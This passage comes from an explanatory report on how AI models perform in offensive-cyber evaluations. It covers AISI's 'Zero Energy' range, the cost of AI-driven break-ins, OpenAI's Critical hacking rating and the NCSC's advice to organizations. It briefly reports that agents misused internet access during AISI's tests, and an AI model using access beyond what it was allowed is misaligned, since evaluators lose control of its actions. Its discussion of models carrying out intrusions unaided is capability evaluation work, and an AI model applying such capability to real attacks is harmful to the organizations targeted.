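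In another respect the test was harder than real life, because it gave the models only one target. A criminal who will take money from anyone can scan thousands of companies and attack the weakest. Irregular argues that small firms have escaped expert attacks mostly because experts are scarce and have better targets. It adds that a model could change this by doing only the step that used to require a specialist, since a person can do the rest.

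A rough formula shows how these differences change the price:

`cost per real break-in = (model cost + other costs per target) / (share of targets where the attack works × chance of not being stopped)`

Suppose an attacker pays $168 for the model, as in the test, and $500 for a stolen login and a server. If the attack would work on half of all targets, and defenders miss it one time in five, each successful break-in costs on average $668 / (0.5 × 0.2) = $6,680. That is about 40 times the test's figure, but still a modest sum for an organized criminal group. All the numbers except the $168 are invented, but they show that a real attack can cost many times more than a test indicates and still be a serious danger. If a security team stops every attempt, the attack fails whatever the budget.

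The reported price of the model's work may also be too high. AISI says a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the model's results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Costs are also falling. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's and took 64% less time, so most of the saving probably came from the model doing less work rather than from cheaper tokens.

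Safety concerns have made some tests less like real attacks. AISI used to give agents internet access so their tools would match an attacker's. After agents misused that access, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened the controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A criminal's agent may therefore have tools that a tested agent lacks.

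The scores probably overstate the danger to a well-run organization that monitors its network and understate the danger to a neglected one that doesn't.

### How developers and governments use the scores

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it confirmed the designation in September. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

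The Zero Energy results came three months later. Constantin reports that AISI thinks they support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. They fit the second condition best, since the models received only a goal and invented new techniques to reach it, though the setup error leaves some doubt about whether they did this "from beginning to end". The evidence for the first condition is weaker, because Irregular found that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The two findings don't contradict each other, because Irregular attacked individual products, while AISI's range tested the defenses of a whole network.

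OpenAI's definition has no cost limit, so a model that needs $50,000 for an attack meets it just as one that needs $50 does. Failing a test with a low spending cap is therefore weak evidence that a model is below the threshold. Once a model has crossed the threshold, cost matters because it affects how many people could use the model for attacks.

A model's failure on a task is also weak evidence that the next model will fail. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. A developer that waited for the first success before preparing stronger safeguards would have had no time to build them. OpenAI avoided this problem in August by treating doubt as a reason for caution and saying it could not rule out the Critical level.

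The NCSC used the same results to advise organizations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine quotes Haigh's warning that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He told organizations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date, fix flaws within hours instead of days, and take offline any systems that nobody can update or monitor.

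Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice is new. It would protect a company from human attackers too, so it makes sense even if Zero Energy exaggerates what models can do.

People also cite hacking scores in support of broader claims. Burnham warned in November that AI systems might soon build themselves without human control. ITPro reports that he drew on AISI's research, including its finding that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling in under five months. That trend is good evidence that models are getting better at hacking, but it doesn't show whether they can design their successors.
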